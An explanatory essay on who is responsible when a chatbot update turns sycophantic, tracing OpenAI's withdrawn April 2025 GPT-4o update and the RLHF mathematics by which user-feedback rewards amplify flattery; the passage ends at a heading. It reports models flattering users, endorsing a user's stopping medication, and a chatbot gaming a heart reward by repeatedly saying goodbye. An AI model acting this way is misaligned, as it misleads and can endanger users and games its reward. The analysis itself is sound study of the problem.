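# Attributing responsibility when harmful AI model traits emerge from no single decision

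## How a chatbot update is made, and what it means to be responsible for one

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. The company behind the chatbot trains the model further to act as an assistant and keeps revising it after release, often several times a year. Sometimes a revised model has a harmful trait that nobody at the company intended. Assigning responsibility means finding the choices that produced the trait, then deciding whether the people who made those choices deserve blame, whether preventing the trait was their job, and whether anybody owes compensation.

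A well-documented case is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter, agree with or validate the user when the situation calls for correction or candour. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a rule against it in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Under the rule, the assistant should act as a "firm sounding board" and not dole out praise (OpenAI, 2025). In one example, a user shares a haiku about eating a McRib in a hotel room. Both sample replies are warm about the poem, but the acceptable one mentions that it departs from the usual 5-7-5 syllables, and the one OpenAI marks as a violation does not. Anthropic has a similar rule for its model, Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that concern for users' wellbeing means Claude should avoid being sycophantic.

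The models still flatter people. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026, after the constitution came out. An automated grader, which can misjudge, found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of them and in 25% of those about relationships. OpenAI puts compliance with its whole Model Spec, in which flattery is only one topic, at 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking.

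According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change to the rules, dozens of people have contributed text, and a broad group from across the company approves the final version. OpenAI also concedes there that training can "inadvertently teach behavior inconsistent with the Model Spec", and says it treats such cases as serious bugs. Nobody therefore designed or approved the flattery, even though people wrote and approved the rule against it.

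### Sycophancy and warranted agreement

Agreeing with a user is often right. Suppose a tenant pastes in a lease and writes, "I can leave whenever I like, can't I?" "Yes" is correct if the lease allows it but wrong if the lease has a twelve-month minimum, although the model may just have misread the lease. To separate sycophancy from such mistakes, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts a reply as sycophantic agreement only if the model gives the right answer to a neutral question. The "yes" is therefore sycophantic if the model finds the twelve-month minimum when someone asks how long the tenant must stay, but misses it when the tenant hopes to be free to leave.

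Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a more general test with three necessary conditions. The user must give a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a flattering self-description. The reply must shift towards that cue. The shift must also damage the reply's accuracy, its scrutiny of the user's premises, its caveats or something else that keeps it tied to the evidence. The last condition excludes sympathy for the tenant's situation and a change of answer after the tenant produced an amendment removing the minimum term.

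On this definition, a reply can be sycophantic without containing a false statement, as the haiku example shows. The definition therefore captures the problem better, but it is also harder to apply. Li and colleagues have tried it on only 48 items, so it is unclear how well graders would agree on difficult cases at scale. However, a lab that counts only agreement with false claims will miss a model that is factually accurate but overpraises every essay.

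### From base model to release

The fullest public description of how an update is made is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company wrote after withdrawing an update in April 2025. *Open Character Training* (2025), a paper on shaping an assistant's persona, notes that the leading labs do not disclose their full methods. The outline below follows OpenAI's account of its practice at that time.

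Developers start with a base model, which has learned to continue text but not yet to behave as an assistant. They often reuse an existing one, so the update also reflects earlier teams' decisions about which text to include in the training data.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate selected responses written by people or other models. If many of the examples open with a compliment, the model will tend to open with one too. Labs also use SFT to adjust the model's personality. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, describes much of that work as controlling the exact language in the training data, down to removing stock phrases such as "Certainly". It adds that the resulting changes are small and often don't show up on standard benchmarks.

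In reinforcement learning (RL) the model writes its own responses, the training system scores them, and the model becomes more likely to produce responses like the high-scoring ones. Each score is a reward signal. One signal might track whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, another whether users like it. In the simplest arrangement the total reward is a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

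where each r is a signal's score for the response and each w is the weight that the developers give to that signal. As OpenAI explains, the choice of signals and their relative weights shape how the model behaves at the end of training.

A made-up case shows how changing one weight can change which reply wins. A user shares a poor business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for how much users like it, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. With weights of 0.7 on quality and 0.3 on liking, the candid reply wins by 0.68 to 0.62. With equal weights, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.60. The flattering reply wins whenever the weight on quality is below 0.625. An engineer who lowered that weight from 0.7 to 0.5 would have edited one number, and could sincerely describe the edit as listening more to users.

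Several teams usually have changes ready at once. OpenAI tests many small adjustments independently, then combines them into a single candidate model. This is efficient, but it allows for interaction effects, where two or more changes together do something that differs from the sum of their separate effects. Ten changes can form 1,023 combinations, and testing each alone and then all ten together covers only eleven of them. Anthropic has had the same difficulty explaining an improvement. Its newer models were less sycophantic, but so much else had changed between generations that it could not say how much its new training data had contributed.

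The candidate then goes through offline evaluations, tests run on fixed sets of prompts before any user sees the model. OpenAI's covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Some of its safety evaluations could also block a launch, but these dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. Evaluations of other misbehaviour, such as deception, served more to track progress. A trait that no test measures can pass through this stage unrecorded.

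Experts who know the Model Spec well also talk to the candidate model to catch what automated tests miss. OpenAI's staff call these conversations "vibe checks". The checks produce impressions, which are harder to chart than benchmark scores.

If the candidate still looks promising, the company runs an A/B test. Randomly chosen users get the new version, and analysts compare their behaviour with that of users on the old one. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between side-by-side responses, and patterns of use. These are proxy metrics, measurable stand-ins for what the company wants, such as benefit to users. They can mislead, because a person who enjoys bad advice may click thumbs-up on it.

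Finally, somebody has to decide whether to release the model. The evidence includes benchmark and safety results, user metrics and the testers' impressions, which may well conflict.

### Choices outside training

Much of what users experience is set outside training. A company can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, without retraining the model. Outside businesses that build products on Claude (Anthropic calls them operators) typically write their own. A memory feature carries information from earlier conversations into new ones, and personality settings let users pick a tone or give custom instructions. OpenAI notes that its Model Spec describes the model, not the entire product, and that memory and custom instructions also matter. The same checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from one point in its training, can therefore behave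 quite differently in two products.

Labs publish far more about these steps than about who approves them. Large developers tend to divide the work as follows, though titles and boundaries vary.

| Choice | Who usually decides | What record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Research leads; executives for the computing budget | Data inventory, training settings, checkpoints |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Data teams and researchers | Dataset versions, instructions to writers |
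| Reward signals and weights | Researchers | Configuration files, training logs |
| Merging changes | Lead of the model update | List of included changes, separate test results |
| Offline evaluations | Evaluation and safety teams | Score tables, pass marks |
| Hands-on checks | Model designers and other expert testers | Notes and chat messages, often informal |
| A/B test | Product managers and data scientists | Choice of metrics, results dashboard |
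| Release | Product and research leads; executives for big launches | Sign-off, perhaps minutes |
| System prompt | Product and model-behaviour staff; operators in their own products | Version history |
| Memory and personality settings | Product managers and engineers | Design documents, feature logs |

These records preserve what someone did much better than why they did it. A configuration file will show that a weight went from 0.7 to 0.5 on a certain day. Unless the engineer wrote a note, it will not show what she expected to happen or whether anyone had warned her, and blame depends on those facts. OpenAI also admits that no one person can keep the full set of behaviours, the training process and the consequences in their head.

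### Four senses of "responsible"

Even a complete record would not settle who is responsible, because "responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this in 1968 with a story, retold in the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*, about a sea captain who lost his ship. The captain said the winter storms were responsible for the loss. A criminal court found him responsible for negligence, a civil court held him responsible for the loss of life and property, and he was also morally responsible for the deaths. Hart sorted such uses into role, causal, liability and capacity responsibility, where capacity responsibility is a person's ability to understand and control what they do.

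Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, adapt the scheme to AI. They assume that the people concerned have capacity, and they add moral responsibility as a separate sense. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on military teams of humans and AI, presents similar distinctions as questions: what made this happen, who is answerable for it, who is liable, and whose duty was it to act?

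Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome, whether or not one is at fault. Porter and colleagues deliberately define it broadly, so that an actor need only be one cause among several. They suggest testing whether the contribution was a necessary part of some set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. For example, a model might undergo three changes, any two of which would be enough to make it sycophantic. The model would still be sycophantic without any one of them, so a test that asks "would it have happened without this?" would count none of them as a cause. Porter and colleagues' preferred test counts all three, because each is a necessary part of a sufficient pair.

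Blameworthiness means being a fair target of moral criticism, which usually requires some knowledge of the risk and some control over it. *What's my role?* (2024), a related paper on safety-critical systems, gives the common view that causing an outcome is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. The model can cause harm, but Porter and colleagues do not think it can be blameworthy, because it cannot choose to act otherwise.

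Role responsibility is a job, assigned in advance, of preventing an outcome or answering for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes it as prospective, in contrast to blame and punishment, which are retrospective. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for a harm or be penalised for it. It can apply to people who did nothing themselves. *What's my role?* notes that a party can be vicariously responsible without having contributed causally, as when an employer pays for an employee's mistake.

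An invented example shows how causal responsibility, role responsibility, blame and legal liability can fall on different parties. A researcher adds a reward signal that she built from thumbs-up clicks. She tests it alone, as the company's procedure requires, and finds nothing wrong. Combined with a colleague's change to the training data, the signal makes the released model sycophantic, and the model praises a user's plan to stop taking his heart medicine. He falls ill. The researcher is causally responsible, but it is hard to blame her for an interaction she had no reason to expect. The head of model behaviour has role responsibility because catching such problems is his job. He had asked in writing for a sycophancy test, but a vice-president refused in order to keep the launch date. She had both the warning and the power to act on it, so she is the most natural target of blame. If the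 user sues and wins, the company may have to pay even though none of the three employees personally owes him anything.

Small changes to the story can change the answers. If the researcher had seen her model praising terrible essays and left that out of her report, her causal contribution would be the same, but she would be much more to blame. The head of model behaviour had a badly designed job. Porter and colleagues suggest that a role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. His role was hardly achievable, because he was expected to prevent flattery without a test for it or any power to delay a launch.

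Companies tend not to specify in their statements which sense of responsibility they mean. Askell and colleagues describe Anthropic as "ultimately responsible for Claude", and say that operators take on responsibility for appropriate use within their own platforms. These statements most naturally read as assigning roles to different organisations. An investigator would still have to work out how to divide blame among the researchers, data teams, product managers and executives inside one organisation, a difficulty that philosophers call the problem of many hands.

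## The GPT-4o update of April 2025, decision by decision

The problem of many hands is easiest to see in the update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, because the company and its employees have described many of the choices behind it. The update changed GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI says the new version flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

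OpenAI explained the update twice within a week of its release, in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and in the longer account of 2 May. Much of what else is known comes from two newspaper investigations. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), in the New York Times, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymous. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), in the Wall Street Journal, relied on unnamed people who had worked on the model. All of these sources need some caution, because OpenAI had a reputation to protect and employees speaking months later may remember their warnings as clearer than they were.

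### From counting visits to training on users' choices

The chain of decisions starts about two years before the update. Nick Turley joined OpenAI in 2022 to help develop products that would make money, and was head of ChatGPT by 2025. He told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Some colleagues objected, because until then researchers had cared much more about whether a demonstration impressed people than about whether anyone kept using it.

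Counting visits had an ordinary purpose, since a product team needs to know whether people use the product. The counting did not itself change the model, but it gave managers a number for comparing versions, and by April 2025 the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. OpenAI's spokesperson defends the measure by arguing that people return to a tool they find useful.

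The next choice did affect the model. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which is better. According to Schechner and colleagues, this happened millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of users' choices. Staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". The people who introduced it have not been named.

The evidence for LUPO was mixed. Prerelease versions of GPT-4o that had trained heavily on users' choices barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. But an anonymous version did far better than OpenAI staff had expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors compare responses from two models and pick one. Internal dashboards also showed a rise in daily users that one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump. People may have preferred the model partly for better writing or a more pleasant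 tone and partly for its flattery, but votes between two responses can't separate these causes.

Some staff warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them in later updates because users responded so well. Employees had similar worries in 2020, when they argued over Replika, an app for creating AI companions that ran on OpenAI's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at the time, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm from chatbots built to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". These warnings are stronger evidence against the organisation than against any one engineer, because someone adjusting a reward signal in 2025 may never have heard about the Replika argument.

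OpenAI was also used to releasing personality changes that it could not fully describe. In release notes from August 2024, it announced an update that users "tend to prefer" and admitted that it was still working out how to measure and explain how the responses differed.

On 27 March 2025 OpenAI released another version, which staff called GG. In the release notes, OpenAI promised better coding, closer attention to instructions and a more "intuitive, creative, and collaborative" feel. The programmer Willison (2025) recorded that GG rose to second place on LM Arena. OpenAI went back to this version a month later.

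### What went into HH

For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes. They wanted gains in science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI chose the handful of versions that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety, then tried those on users. The winning version was called HH.

OpenAI says the candidate improvements included better use of user feedback, changes involving memory, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. The company has not named the people or teams behind them.

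The user-feedback change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong with the answer. OpenAI now thinks the signal probably amplified the sycophancy, since users sometimes favour agreeable responses. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that the company trained a separate model to predict users' clicks and used its predictions as the reward. That model would have learned from responses rated one at a time, whereas reward models usually learn from pairs of responses. Lambert writes about language-model training but was working from OpenAI's posts, so this is an informed guess.

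OpenAI's statements leave it unclear how new the signal was. On 29 April OpenAI said it normally used thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to teach its models. Three days later it described the clicks as an additional signal that the update had introduced. The statements could both be accurate if the clicks had previously served another purpose, such as selecting examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the update was the first to use them directly in reinforcement learning. An investigator would want to know whether the signal was new, because adding it would have been a large change. If it was already in use, the person who seemed to have added it may only have raised its weight, and whoever first put the clicks into training shares the causal responsibility.

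OpenAI changed memory to make ChatGPT more useful. It has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence that it does so broadly. Lambert notes that such features are very hard to test, because testers would have to invent users with realistic histories. A fixed set of prompts without those histories would not reveal that a model flatters people more as it learns about them.

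OpenAI does not explain how fresher data might have contributed. The data may be on the list only because it changed at the same time as the other items.

The release process had no test for sycophancy. The Model Spec already discouraged the behaviour, staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", and OpenAI had researchers studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of this work had become part of the pre-launch checks. A test was clearly feasible, since OpenAI was already developing one and Anthropic had built one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Possibly nobody decided against having a test, and staff kept putting it off for more urgent work.

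Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) also points to departures from OpenAI's safety teams and cuts to safety testing time over the preceding year. It offers no evidence that either affected HH, though they would make the missing test less surprising.

The strongest argument for HH then came from the A/B test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. This was real evidence, but it was less independent than it looked, because the company had been training GPT-4o on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and side-by-side choices, which its A/B tests also counted. A model trained to win clicks will tend to do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its advice has improved.

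### The testers' unease and the decision to release

HH still had to pass a hands-on check by Model Behavior, the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

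In OpenAI's milder account, some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

The two accounts could both be true. The Slack discussion may have run alongside the formal testing without becoming part of its results. People may also have classified gushing praise differently, some as a problem of "tone" and others as sycophancy. Or OpenAI may have chosen the word "explicitly" carefully. The dates of the Slack messages and whatever summary reached the people deciding on the launch would probably settle the question.

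If those people heard only that something felt off, they took a chance on a vague warning. They are considerably more to blame if they heard that the model was flattering users, because they would then have overridden a specific warning about behaviour that the company's rules discouraged.

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and has since called this the wrong decision. The word "only" understates the role of the testers, whose job was to catch what the metrics missed. Their disagreement with the metrics was a reason to find out what they had noticed. But the review process did not formally treat a personality problem as grounds for blocking a launch, so the testers' hunch had to be weighed against many good results.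 Lambert, who is fairly sympathetic, estimates that a lab checks hundreds of signals before a release, and thinks researchers naturally trust measurements over a gut feeling.

Nobody has publicly identified the person who gave the final approval, and OpenAI uses "we" in its posts. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Turley was overseeing the update, but not that he made the decision, either alone or with others. In July 2025, Georgetown Law still listed who was accountable for authorising the release among the questions it wanted OpenAI to answer.

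Accounts of OpenAI's motive also differ. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a company where return rates had become important and "performance metrics won out over vibes". Lambert, writing in May 2025, before their reporting came out, argues that the episode was a mistake in training and evaluation. He says the people who shape model behaviour at the leading labs aren't thinking about user retention at all.

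Both could be right, because one group trained the candidates and another chose among them. Suppose every researcher ignores retention and tries only to make the model helpful. They produce five candidates that vary slightly in how much they flatter, and a product team picks the one that brings back the most users. If flattery brings users back, the company will tend to release the more flattering candidates, even though neither group was trying to make the model flattering.

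### Four days in April

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI's release notes mentioned better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive in guiding conversations. The Model Behavior team may well have experienced this proactivity as eagerness to keep the conversation going. If so, part of the problem was an intended feature that had gone too far.

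Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that by 26 April he had conceded that the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the model replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law cites a more worrying report that ChatGPT said it was proud of a user who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls.

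The A/B test may have been right about what users liked. Most people in it may have preferred HH by a small margin, while a minority found it unbearable and said so in public. An average preference shows little about how bad the worst conversations are.

OpenAI watched the reaction for two days, then made its first fix by changing the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April. Willison published a comparison of leaked copies, which showed that OpenAI had replaced an instruction to try to "match the user's vibe" with one to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, announced that the company had launched the update with a system message that had unintended effects.

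OpenAI later said that the line about the user's vibe had not caused the problem, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt long before the problem appeared. An old instruction cannot by itself explain a sudden change, but it could have made the newly trained model's behavior worse, a possibility that OpenAI's two posts do not discuss. In July, Georgetown Law was still citing McLaughlin's statement without the correction, so anyone reconstructing the case from early public remarks could easily blame the wrong cause.

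A new prompt could have only a limited effect. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive cited by The Decoder, said that once training has made a model sycophantic, an instruction can't simply switch the behavior off. On Monday 28 April OpenAI began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the earlier version back first, followed by paying users.

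### One culprit or several changes

That Monday the teams responsible for ChatGPT met in an improvised war room to find the cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams examined what had gone into HH and found that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. In its post the next day, OpenAI similarly said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

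By Friday, OpenAI was now saying that several changes "may have played a part" in combination. It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, but it called this an early assessment.

Part of the disagreement is only about wording, because the model's total reward is a weighted sum. In the invented business plan example from earlier, the candid reply beat the flattering one by 0.68 to 0.62. Suppose engineers keep both existing weights and add a thumbs signal with a weight of 0.2, on which the candid reply scores 0.5 and the flattering reply scores 0.9. The totals become 0.78 and 0.80, so the flattering reply wins. One engineer could describe this same sum as putting too much weight on user feedback, and another as weakening the main signal.

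The accounts conflict over whether the other changes mattered. If the weight on user feedback was enough by itself to cause the problem, OpenAI could have fixed HH by reducing that weight, and the memory and data teams had little to do with what happened. If the combination of changes mattered, reducing the weight might have left some of the flattery, and changing memory might also have helped.

OpenAI could investigate this by training versions that each leave out one ingredient. Its posts report no such experiment, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not say how the teams examined the ingredients. The teams may have had better evidence than they published, because they could already compare many candidates with slightly different recipes. But Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had released only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification.

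On the public evidence, user feedback is the best-supported contributor. Every account includes it, and it could have had this effect in an obvious way. The case for memory is weaker, because OpenAI says it has seen memory have this effect only in some cases. The case for fresher data rests on little more than timing.

LUPO makes it harder to identify a single culprit. Schechner and colleagues say that a shift towards relying on user feedback helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, and they trace that reliance back to before the model's launch. The war room was comparing HH with the previous version, which can show why the flattery suddenly got worse but not why the previous version was already flattering users, because the comparison can't reveal the effect of anything the two versions shared.

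### Why the rollback left the flattery in place

A rollback has the same limitation, since it removes only what changed between the two versions. OpenAI went back to GG, a month-old version. Engineers had kept training the model on users' choices in the updates after GPT-4o's launch, so GG presumably had any tendency to flatter users that this training had produced.

During the crisis, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that this includes GG. Altman and other company leaders had also received a wave of puzzling emails in March, before HH came out in late April, from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Some of the emails may have predated GG too, which came out on March 27. OpenAI's posts nevertheless described the restored version's behaviour as "more balanced", which was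 probably true compared with HH.

OpenAI could have returned to a version before GG, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. It could not restore an older personality and keep the newer coding ability without more training, because a checkpoint can only be restored whole.

Whoever chose GG knew more than the people who had approved HH. Before the April release, staff had disagreed about whether there was a serious problem. By the time of the rollback, the chief executive had publicly acknowledged one, so the company knowingly accepted the flattery that remained in ChatGPT after 29 April in return for a known benefit. That may have been a reasonable choice for a few weeks, since older versions had their own faults and OpenAI said it was working on fixes.

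HH was in general use for about four days, too short to account for most of the harm since linked to GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Some users spent weeks or months in such conversations. How much the model contributed to these crises remains contested, and Schechner and colleagues report that OpenAI and others consider it unclear whether the people affected would have become ill anyway.

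### The return to user signals

In the spring, OpenAI declared a "code orange" over sycophancy and put more resources into the problem. It also says it adjusted its training to keep user feedback from influencing future models too much. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less agreeable and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Experts who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries agreed that GPT-5 was safer.

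Many users found GPT-5 cold, and the backlash forced OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). Some of them had come to think of the old model as a friend. Flattery was probably only part of what they missed, but OpenAI could not restore GPT-4o's warmth without its other habits.

In October Turley declared another "Code Orange", this time about growth. He told all employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

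Altman then declared a "code red" in December, after Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models on LM Arena. He told staff to pause side projects and improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", and said the company should top rankings like LM Arena. He also wanted more personalisation, which lets the chatbot use earlier conversations and facts about the user. Schechner and colleagues note that the plan meant relying more on the kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic.

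Altman believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of the approach, and a spokeswoman said that the company balanced user feedback with expert review and extensive testing. They may have been right, since a feedback signal is less dangerous in a company that tests for sycophancy. But the people making these decisions knew more than their predecessors had. When engineers began training GPT-4o on users' choices, the warnings came from a few colleagues. By December 2025, OpenAI had published its own explanation of how user feedback could make a model too agreeable, so anyone who increased the influence of that feedback again could hardly call the risk unforeseeable.

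OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. That June, 42 state attorneys general demanded the company's records on sycophancy and user retention (Tech Times, *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe*, 2026). In October, eight states sued OpenAI (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). The records may eventually show who approved HH and what the testers had told them.

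## How reward signals and A/B tests select for flattery

A lab selects among replies in reinforcement learning and among candidate models in an A/B test. If people tend to score flattering replies highly, both steps favour flattery. This explains why so many ordinary decisions pushed HH, the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew, towards flattery, whereas a list of who approved it would not.

The scores are usually decent proxies for the quality of a reply. But when a lab optimises for a score, there are often easier ways to raise it than writing better replies. This is Goodhart's law: once people turn a measure into a target, it stops being a good measure. The law alone isn't enough to predict which bad habit will appear or how strong it will be, because that depends on what the high-scoring replies have in common.

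### How training amplifies a habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that training makes a behaviour more common when it tends to go with high reward among the starting model's replies.

In one of their test prompts, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise, and says he thinks it can. Muscle can't turn into fat. Some of the starting model's replies will agree with him and others will correct him.

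The usual training method adjusts the model to increase reward, with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In the ideal case, each reply's new probability is its starting probability multiplied by e^(βr), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here r is the reply's reward, and β is the strength of the push towards reward, which grows as the lab relaxes the penalty.

It follows that the average of any behaviour changes by its covariance with e^(βr), divided by a scaling factor Z. (Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together.) For a yes-or-no behaviour, such as agreeing with a false claim, the formula becomes:

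shift = p₁ · p₀ · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

- p₁ is the share of the starting model's replies that agree, and p₀ is the share that don't.
- m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among the agreeing replies, and m₀ is the average among the others.
- Z is the average of e^(βr) over all replies, which equals p₁m₁ + p₀m₀.

Since Z and the two shares are positive, the sign of m₁ − m₀ decides whether agreement goes up or down.

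Suppose the starting model agrees about the muscle 30% of the time, corrections get a reward of 0, agreeing replies get 0.5, and β is 1. Then m₀ is 1, m₁ is e^0.5 (about 1.65), and Z is about 1.19. The shift is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.65 / 1.19, or about 0.11, so the trained model agrees about 41% of the time.

The amount of flattery also depends on the penalty and the starting model. With the same rewards and β at 4, the model would agree 76% of the time, so an engineer who relaxes the penalty can make the model much more flattering without changing any reward signal. If the starting model agreed only 1% of the time, the original settings would raise that to 1.6%. An earlier team that made the model surer of its facts would therefore have limited the damage from a later team's mistake.

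A stronger push toward higher reward can even turn a rise in agreement into a fall. Suppose every agreeing reply gets a reward of 1, while 90% of corrections get 0 and the other 10%, which are unusually good, get 3. Agreement rises when β, the strength of the push, is 0.5 but falls when β is 1, because a stronger push gives more weight to the rare excellent replies. A trial run with a small β may therefore show the opposite change from the full run.

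In this kind of training, the rewards come from a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of replies. Shapira and colleagues show that the strength of those preferences matters as well as their number. For example, raters might prefer agreement to correction 60% of the time for nine in ten agreeing replies, but reject the tenth 99 times in 100 because it is so fawning. Raters would still choose the agreeing reply in 54% of all comparisons, but the reward model would score agreement slightly lower on average, because the rejections of fawning replies are so lopsided. How often raters choose agreement is therefore not enough to predict whether training will favor it.

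Shapira and colleagues then tested three public reward models. They took factual questions and added either a user's mistaken guess or a challenge to the model's first answer ("Are you sure?"). For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing replies and 64 corrections and scored them with each reward model. The agreeing replies received the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

They also tested whether this lean predicts the effect of optimisation. A separate model wrote several replies to each prompt, and they kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies grew, the chosen reply agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward leaned towards agreement, and less often on the others.

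This second result is more convincing. The 30–40% figure comes from small public reward models, and commercial labs often use much larger ones. Shapira and colleagues also used different instructions to produce the agreeing and the correcting replies, so part of the gap may come from reward models scoring an encouraging tone higher. On most prompts the correction received the higher reward, but a reward model with that record can still train a model to flatter people on a large minority of questions.

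### How a new signal dilutes an old one

The same formula shows roughly how much it can matter when other changes weaken the main reward signal, as OpenAI suspected they had with HH.

The model again starts out agreeing with the false claim 30% of the time, and β is still 1. The main reward now penalises agreement by 1, which lowers the rate to about 14%. The team then adds a signal based on user feedback, which happens to reward agreement by 1. The main reward is weighted 0.6 and the new signal 0.4. The total reward for agreeing is now 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × (+1), or −0.2, and the model agrees about 26% of the time.

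Nobody in this example rewarded flattery on purpose. The total reward still penalises agreement, and the 26% rate is still below the 30% where training began. An engineer who compares the model before and after reinforcement learning will conclude that training made it less sycophantic, but a user who compares it with the last release will find that it agrees with false claims nearly twice as often. Both are right, so an investigator who asks only one of them will get a misleading answer.

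Meta has published an experiment of this kind on its own chatbot. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict when a user would put a heart on a reply. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and gave the heart signal a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They tested the three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts for each.

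| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score fell although its weight never changed. Han and colleagues think some such trade-off is unavoidable, because a training run has a limited budget and whatever goes into winning hearts can't go into helpfulness. They write that hearts increased while helpfulness and safety were maintained, but that description fits the moderate version much better than the aggressive one.

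The goodbyes are an example of Goodhart's law. Users often put a heart on the last message of a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who were still typing.

Users also gave hearts to only about one message in a thousand, so a 28% rise means roughly 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. That was enough to make the result statistically clear, but reactions to a tiny share of messages were steering how the chatbot spoke to everybody.

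Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, so their experiment is better evidence for dilution than for flattery. Their findings still point towards flattery. The chatbot became more "positive and bubbly", the number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, and the heart model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones.

### Whether users prefer flattery

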